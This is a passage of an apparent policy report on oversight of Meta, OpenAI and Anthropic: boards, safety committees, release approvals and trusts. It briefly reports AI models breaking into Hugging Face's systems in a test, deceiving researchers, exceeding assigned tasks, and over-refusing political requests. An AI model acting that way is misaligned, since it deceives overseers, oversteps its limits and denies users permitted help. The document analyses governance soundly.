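| Share of recommendations adopted in whole or part | Roughly 75%, by the board's count | July 2026 | Yoshino and Lemos |

Meta's figure of 326 counts replies, including refusals. In its regular reports, Meta sorts these replies by whether it plans to implement a recommendation fully, implement it in part, study its feasibility, or take no further action. Another category covers recommendations that Meta says describe work it already does. A board committee later looks for published evidence that Meta made the change. A recommendation can therefore count as done in Meta's records but unproven in the board's. The board can also record a change as made when Meta had first said it would only study the idea.

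The 75% figure also combines full and partial adoption. Yoshino and Lemos write of Meta "adopting" recommendations, while Engadget reports that Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of them. Neither version gives the share that Meta carried out completely. The figure also weights every recommendation equally, so a clearer notice to users counts as much as a change to Meta's election policy. Meta might have made some of the changes without the board. The figure is decent evidence that Meta takes the board's advice seriously, but it can't show how much the advice changed the company.

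Following the board's guidance, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed posts after governments reported them as illegal. Turner reports that over one year notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The board also persuaded Meta to label manipulated media, in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. Yoshino says he cared mostly about binding power before he joined the board. He now thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its binding rulings, because many of the rulings corrected mistakes that Meta would have recognised if anyone had looked properly.

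The labelling case also shows that a recommendation counted as "adopted" may resolve little. Meta introduced its new labels, but *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the board called the company's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". The board can't order Meta to improve those rules, though it can order the company to take down a particular fake, as it did in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (Oversight Board), where it found hate speech against refugees.

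### Critics of the board, and its replies

The first activist critics thought the board was too weak and too slow. In July 2020, before the board had heard a case, a coalition of civil rights, press freedom and environmental groups urged the board's American members to resign unless they gained the power to act swiftly against voter suppression and climate denial on Facebook. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) announced the campaign. That September, a group of journalists, academics and civil rights leaders launched the Real Facebook Oversight Board, partly because they expected the official board to do little before the US presidential election in November. The official board did not issue its first decisions until January 2021.

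Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual posts after the fact misses the most important moderation decisions. A company makes those decisions earlier, when it designs its products, sets the sensitivity of its automated filters and decides how many moderators to hire for each language. The board has no binding power over any of them, or over the algorithm that ranks posts. It might reverse a wrongful deletion but leave in place the filter that caused it, which could then make the same mistake on many other posts.

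The board's defenders reply that the alternative was worse. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, write that Facebook used to decide alone what billions of people could say, and that 95% of those people now live outside the United States. The board has also tried to look beyond individual posts by publishing advisory opinions on whole policies and, more recently, beginning to review how Meta disables accounts.

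Critics also complain that the board takes too few cases. It has published about 40 decisions a year, out of millions of requests. Dividing Meta's funding by the number of decisions gives about $1.4 million each, but this overstates the cost because the money also pays for recommendations and future work. Klonick considers the complaint about volume misguided, since most of the disputed posts involve simple errors that Meta is happy to reverse. This is a good answer to anyone who expected the board to correct every mistake, but not to Douek, whose objection would remain even if the board heard a hundred times as many cases.

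Klonick also says that senior Meta executives who once tried to kill the board have come to appreciate it, and that the policy team loves it because the board does so much hard thinking for them. In her experience, sceptical civil society groups have warmed to it too. Her account is worth taking seriously because she has watched the board for years, but executives can also grow fond of an overseer because it puts little burden on them.

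### The January 2025 policy changes

In January 2025 Meta made its biggest change to content policy since the board began. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on hate speech and stopped looking proactively for most kinds of violation. Zuckerberg reportedly led the change after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect. Meta had sometimes consulted the board on major policy changes, but Engadget reports that it did not do so this time.

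The board welcomed the revision of fact-checking on the day of the announcement and said that it looked forward to learning the details. But in April 2025, in its first decisions to deal with the changes, it found that Meta had announced them hastily, outside its normal procedure, and had published nothing to show that it had considered the effect on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess those effects and report on them, but it had no power to suspend the new rules in the meantime.

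Even if Meta rewrites a rule to permit some kind of abuse, the board can in principle apply the human rights test, find that a post violates human rights law, and order Meta to remove it. But it would have to do so one post at a time, while Meta applied the new rule to everything else.

Meta chose Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts, over fact-checkers in the United States without consulting the board. It did ask for the board's advice on where and how to expand the system to other countries. In September 2026, when Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board (2026) credited the company with following its advice to test carefully before expanding. The board was still waiting for the first report it had requested, on the criteria Meta would use to judge risks in each country. Meta had also mentioned phasing out fact-checking, and the board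 urged it not to treat the notes as a replacement.

The board responded similarly to Meta's plan for AI moderation. After Meta announced in 2026 that more advanced models would take over much of the work, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the change could have benefits, and asked the company to publish its test results. In October the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had wrongly acted against the "No Kings" protest account in the United States and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It added that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work performs, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

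The board therefore had no part in the most important decision in its field of expertise, despite having issued rulings for nearly four years. Meta broke no promise by leaving it out, since the company had agreed to follow the board's rulings on posts but never to ask its permission before changing the rules.

### The board's proposal to AI companies

Board members began making their case to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). Early in 2026, Suzanne Nossel objected in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the "constitution" Anthropic had written for its Claude models was about "vibes, not rights".

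In July, Yoshino and Lemos made the most detailed proposal, which calls for AI companies to create independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would have irrevocable funding, a defined remit and a duty to act. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. The company would have to obey the body's binding decisions and reply publicly to its recommendations. The body would judge the company by standards that management can't change whenever they become inconvenient.

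*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, September 2026) draws on Nossel's time at Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The story illustrates credible commitment well, provided that the crew do not depend on Odysseus for their wages or have to obey him when he changes his mind.

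The Oversight Board then published an open letter to AI companies on 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board argued that an oversight body needs a diverse membership, can't work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

All these authors have an interest in the outcome, because their board wants new clients and depends on one company whose commitment runs only to 2028. A person familiar with the board told Engadget that some AI companies have privately signalled that they are open to working with it, and Nossel denied that she was pitching the board to Anthropic. As of July 2026 no other company had publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Yoshino and Lemos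 disclose their membership and call the board "far from perfect". The authors' interest gives them a reason to emphasise the 200 rulings Meta obeyed more than the events of January 2025, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### What carries over from judging posts to judging models

Some of the Oversight Board's design would work better for AI models than for posts. Meta's board can hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes that reach it, whereas an AI company releases few enough major models that a panel could examine every one. Rules on tenure, dismissal and public replies don't depend on what the board reviews.

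Meta's perfect compliance with two hundred rulings is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an expensive order. Taking down a post usually costs Meta nothing, and even the Hun Sen ruling put at risk only its business in one fairly small market. An AI company ordered to hold back a finished model could lose hundreds of millions of dollars and its lead over competitors.

Timing is also a problem. Ninety days is tolerable for a ruling on a post, and Meta can restore one it deleted by mistake. For a model release, ninety days might be longer than the company's lead over its rivals. If the panel waits until after release, the harm may be irreversible, particularly if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The founding member writing in Just Security accepts that a body reacting only to individual cases would be too slow for AI, and wants one with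 the mandate and resources to anticipate risks.

The panel would also need a standard to apply. Human rights law covers censorship, discrimination and fair notice extensively, but it doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Yoshino and Lemos suggest that a company's own published commitments could be the standard, and give Meta's community standards as an example. The example is awkward because Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 without consulting either of them. AI companies also revise their commitments. According to Just Security, Anthropic removed a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards from its safety policy in February 2026. A panel that enforced company standards would need some control over when the company could change them.

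Board members can judge a post with help from translators and regional experts. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous takes technical skill, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that it also takes deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. A board of constitutional lawyers and former politicians could not assess a model alone.

The Oversight Board's experience is most relevant to how released models treat their users. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the board prompted ten models from several companies to write politically critical material. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about places that restrict it. The board needed no company's permission for the test, and the question is similar to those it has answered for years. A panel with binding power over refusals, account bans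 and users' appeals would be a fairly direct copy of Meta's board.

Other groups approach release decisions through testing. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters on AI governance from the second half of 2026, two of which focus on independent third-party evaluation of models. Evaluators have the technical skill that Meta's board lacks, but finding a danger doesn't give them the authority to stop a release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. She co-chairs Meta's board and so has a stake in the answer, but the question is fair. An AI company could let evaluators test a model and have a separate panel make a binding decision on their findings. The company would then have to let outsiders delay its main product, which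 Meta has never done.

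## The power to halt a release or dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Although the directors had the legal right to do so, he returned to the job four days later. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to stop a model's release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power a condition of letting the company restructure.

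### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors could share in the profits but could not elect or remove directors, so in theory the board could dismiss management without fear of being replaced by investors.

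The board had six members in November 2023. Two of them, Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November those four voted Altman out. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave very little other explanation.

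Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

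The board gave in and Altman returned to his job, while most of the directors who had removed him (Sutskever, Toner and McCauley) left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to it. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published a summary of these findings but not the full report.

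Toner and McCauley described the events differently in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. Toner said elsewhere that Altman had withheld information from directors. She and McCauley concluded that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make a profit. Taylor and Summers rejected their account.

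These versions conflict less than they seem to. A board that meets a few times a year depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows, so directors who stop trusting him also lose their means of judging whether the company is being careful. The review's finding suggests that no particular product alarmed the board, but it doesn't rule out safety as a factor in the dispute.

### Why the legal power failed

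The directors lost because they controlled the company but could not make anyone work for it. No court overturned the board's vote, and nobody found a flaw in the procedure.

After Microsoft's offer, even a director who was still certain that Altman should go had a good reason to take him back. If the board refused, the nonprofit would keep control of an organisation with almost no staff. The same people would carry on the same research at Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and had no obligation to the nonprofit's mission. If the board reinstated him, the nonprofit would at least keep legal control of an OpenAI that still had its staff.

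The directors made this worse by saying so little. Employees knew what the dismissal might cost them, and the board had given them only one vague phrase to justify it. The directors may have had legal reasons for this, but they had also acted without first securing allies among the staff, the investors or the public.

The episode also endangered the board's power. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and reappointment set off the company's effort to restructure. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

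### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Later that month OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board. The directors on it were Taylor, who chaired it, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine founding members were therefore the chief executive or people who worked for him.

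This first version had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a vote. When the review ended that September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under a new chair, Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) lists the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member, and the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

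This was a real increase in the committee's power within four months. Its members included D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman. But the committee's authority came from a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, and a later board could have withdrawn that authority by passing another resolution.

### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After a year of review and a campaign by outside groups, OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group,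 the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before. The memorandum and OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation divide the main powers as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To appoint OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's board alone | Lasts as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares, called Class N |
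| To remove those directors | The Foundation's board, and also a two-thirds vote of shareholders | Shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months |
| To dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI Group's board | The Foundation can force a dismissal only by replacing directors |
| To halt a release or require other safety measures | The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board | The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority |

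The nonprofit has less power over the chief executive than it had in 2023, when its board could dismiss Altman directly. The Foundation would now have to replace enough of OpenAI Group's directors to change the majority, then rely on the new majority to dismiss him. This would give staff and investors more time to organise.

Shareholders' power to remove directors is a smaller problem than it first appears. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates who had fought the company's plans, objects that any such power weakens the nonprofit's control. But the Foundation owns 26% of the common shares. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes no, other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director. That figure will fall if OpenAI issues new shares. If the Foundation's stake dropped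 to 15%, for example, they would need about 78%. The Foundation would choose the replacement in either case.

The SSC's power to halt a release does not depend on OpenAI's own safety rules. The committee can require safeguards, or stop a model altogether, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Meta's Oversight Board lacked this protection, and could do little when the company rewrote the rules the board was supposed to apply. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main safety document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, but looser thresholds in the new version would not reduce the committee's power.

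The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the company and the Foundation. A right to approve is stronger than a right to object because, if the company needs approval before each major release, the committee can block a release by doing nothing. This could decide whether a model is released, since the directors are part-time and have limited hours to study it. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but need not publish it.

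According to the memorandum, the right will be consistent with earlier practice, but outsiders also know little about that practice. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases", which could describe either arrangement. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution, which is supposed to define the committee's powers.

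### When money may count

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits or anything else. This duty is stricter than the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation, and it also applies to everything members of the SSC do in that role.

The memorandum does not define a safety issue. A model that can break into computer networks obviously raises one, but the erotic chats that OpenAI's well-being council opposed are harder to classify. Directors might treat them as a product decision, where revenue counts, or as a risk to teenagers, which the memorandum separately commits OpenAI to reducing. Whoever classifies the question therefore decides whether the directors may consider revenue. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the duty doesn't explicitly cover areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests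 can also conflict with the mission.

Even when the duty clearly applies, the Foundation could lose a lot of money by being cautious. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. If halting a flagship model took 5% off OpenAI Group's value, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper, about a quarter of the $25 billion it has pledged to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. It also holds a warrant for extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Committee members will certainly know about these sums, though they can't lawfully take them into account.

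### The same people on two boards

At the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The body that was supposed to control the company therefore had almost the same members as the company's board, including Altman.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped write Not For Private Gain's statement, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the near-identical membership of the two boards significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors. A Foundation director who thought the company reckless would mostly be voting on whether to remove himself and his colleagues.

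Both attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap, but their terms differ. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board, including the SSC's chair. California required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board by the same deadline. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sits only on its board. His appointment satisfies Delaware's requirement, but whether it satisfies California's depends on the meaning of "current". He counts if the word covers anyone serving at the deadline. If it covers only people who were already directors in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board.

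Given the date of the memorandum, it seems more likely that an existing director had to step down from the company's board. This would also have separated the boards more than adding one person, which leaves everyone else in two roles. Writing three weeks after the deadline, Stokel-Walker mentions only Kolter and Christiano as directors outside OpenAI Group's board and reports that many of the others still serve on both.

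The other remedy is a yearly course, required for directors who sit on both boards, on the duties they owe in each role. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to teach it. The course may remind directors which interests they are meant to serve at a given meeting, but it doesn't change who they serve with.

The overlap also affects the SSC, since only its chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still sit on the committee and both boards, company directors outnumber the other members, Kolter and Christiano, by three to two. The committee also depends on the Foundation's full board, which chooses its members. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but gives him no fixed term or protection against removal.

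California has some control over changes to the arrangement. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in OpenAI Group's mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Notice is weaker than a veto, but the attorney general kept all his existing legal powers, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his written consent. Before October 2025, OpenAI's directors could have abolished the SSC without telling anyone.

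### How a release gets approved

OpenAI's release process starts with its own staff. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and the Critical threshold if it could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

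An internal team of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework in 2025. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Stokel-Walker reports that the final decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. The SSC oversees these decisions and can intervene.

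GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, is an example of the risks the process has to handle. In August, the company concluded that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had also recently learned that another unreleased model had, during a test, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold, and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing needs. The model that escaped had not been monitored this way because the company had underestimated it.

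On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for such a model, and Altman or his delegate had to accept or reject its advice. The SSC could then have stopped the release.

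In the framework's ordinary sequence, the chief executive makes the decision, and the committee has to find a reason to overturn it. Press reports sometimes overstate the committee's role in this last step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news post, gives the committee the final say over new models, including Astra, which is true only in the sense that nobody in management can overrule a halt.

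This order favours release. By the time the committee considers a model, the company's specialists have reported, the chief executive has probably approved it, and a launch date may be close. Members who object have to explain why they know better than the people who built and tested the model. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically do this alone at a company with thousands of employees, and called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts.

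The process is now also partly regulated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. It serves as the document that California's frontier AI law requires and as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can still revise its methods, but it now answers to regulators as well as its own directors.

### The model that OpenAI held back

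On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

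The SSC seems to have played no public part. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, an OpenAI employee who runs its safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

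The committee may still have been involved. It might have objected in private, or management might have withdrawn the model because it expected an objection. A veto can work well even if it is never used. But if Jain's team would have held the model back anyway, the committee made no difference. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

The timing also made it easier for OpenAI to hold the model back. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and the industry was under pressure over what its models had done. OpenAI still gave something up by holding the model back, which suggests that its internal safety staff have real influence. The SSC's power will matter most when management wants to release a model and the committee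 doesn't, and no such disagreement has become public.

### Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano

Kolter has good access to information about the company. He can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given on safety and security. He understands the technology, and because he has no seat on the company's board, he has no director's duties to its shareholders. But he can't vote at the meetings he observes, and a board made up mostly of the company's directors can replace him.

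Kolter has also said little in public. The Chinese post, dated 10 September 2026, noted that he had not commented publicly on that summer's run of security incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his views. Discretion can be sensible, since managers will tell more to an overseer who doesn't repeat it to reporters. But it also means the public can't know whether a chair argues hard in private or agrees with everything.

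Christiano's views are much better known. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and become a nonvoting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

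In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance that rapidly advancing AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he had joined because he thought the company could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

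A company that wanted a compliant member would be unlikely to choose someone who publishes that on his first day. His past employment at OpenAI counts against his independence, and he may be inclined to trust former colleagues. But he has worked outside the company for five years, and he disagreed publicly before he had anything to gain from keeping quiet. If he later votes for a dangerous release, people will quote his statement against him.

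According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations" in his job as a senior technical adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The footnote does not limit what he can do at OpenAI. Without the recusal, he could have helped the government judge a model whose release he was also overseeing, or test the models of OpenAI's competitors.

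The recusal deals with that conflict, but it also takes one of the government's most experienced people off every model evaluation, including those of companies that have nothing like the SSC. Whether the public gains overall depends on how much he can change at OpenAI, where he has one vote on the committee and none on the company's board.

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC could meet that standard without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many releases it has reviewed, how many it has delayed, and how often it has demanded changes.

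### Whether the settlement strengthened oversight

How strong the settlement looks depends on what it is compared with. It is clearly stronger than the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science and had no say over the business beyond a minority shareholder's rights. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the public better than the earlier proposals. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected.

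The nonprofit has less power than it had under the structure that existed before 2025. It used to control the company's management, and OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, a promise that no longer holds. The Foundation now has a strong say over safety and an indirect say over everything else.

Not For Private Gain still suggests that public oversight may have improved in one way. The attorneys general always had the power to supervise the nonprofit, but they had no regular occasion to use it. Members of the Foundation's board must now be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The attorneys general can also enforce specific promises, which is easier than proving that directors neglected a general duty.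 In principle, they could step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

Aprill said it is "really hard to know" how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. She also said that because so many of the Foundation's directors serve on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreements address her second concern more than her first, since they at least forbid directors to consider profit when they decide on safety. But a director who overestimates a model's safeguards because he wants it to succeed may believe that he is following the rule.

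Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman complicates his claim, since the board did try to impose its judgment. But the attempt failed, so the case doesn't support OpenAI's defenders either.

A halt to one release might be more likely to last than the dismissal was. Employees would have to accept a delay rather than the loss of their leader, and the committee could lift the halt once the company fixed the problem. Shareholders can't vote committee members off the Foundation's board for ordering a halt. The committee could also cite a published legal duty and an attorney general who expects it to act.

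The SSC's ability to halt a release would still depend heavily on the staff. In 2023 nearly all of them sided with the chief executive, while in September 2026 OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman would find it difficult to defy the committee if those researchers supported it. If the committee halted a model that most employees wanted to ship, Microsoft or another rival could again offer them jobs, and the SSC has no more power to make them stay than the old board had.

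## The power to elect directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but other directors decide who sits on it. At Anthropic, the outsiders who serve as trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. If executives ignored the trustees, the trustees could in principle replace a majority of the board those executives answer to. The strength of this power depends on who must approve the trust's choice for one of the four seats, and on who can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

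### From the trustees to management

The trustees exercise their power through the trust's holding of the only share of Class T, a special class of stock that Anthropic created. The share lets the trust elect and remove particular directors, but carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The trust elects four of the seven directors and shareholders elect the other three. Together they oversee the chief executive.

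Most trusts manage property for named beneficiaries. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", a form Delaware permits, in which the trustees serve a stated aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects.

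*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise directors and executives, who are free to disagree. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on rare, extreme ones. For example, they could give the company's leaders a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks when those leaders might prefer to be first to market.

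Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can't block the release, but they can tell the directors what they think and replace directors who won't listen. The new directors could then order management to stop, or dismiss the chief executive. This might take weeks, and the model could be released before then.

It's also unclear whether directors would vote on such a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent to the written power over releases that OpenAI's committee holds.

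The trust gets advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and a transfer of a majority of the shares. An earlier version gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, according to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Five days is enough for trustees to object and call their directors, but it is very little time to find, vet and elect new ones.

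### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

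Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way directors of a nonprofit hospital replace themselves. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Under the prospectus they must also give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, but neither rule lets the company reject a trustee.

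The trustees' one-year terms are unusually short for a body that is supposed to be independent; members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years. Morley and colleagues defend the short term as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often. Because only the other trustees decide whether a trustee stays, the arrangement protects trustees from the company. But it gives very little protection to a trustee who disagrees with the others, who can decline to renew the appointment.

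Frazier called selecting five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence has presumably faded as the membership has changed, though each new trustee's appointment can be traced back to that first selection.

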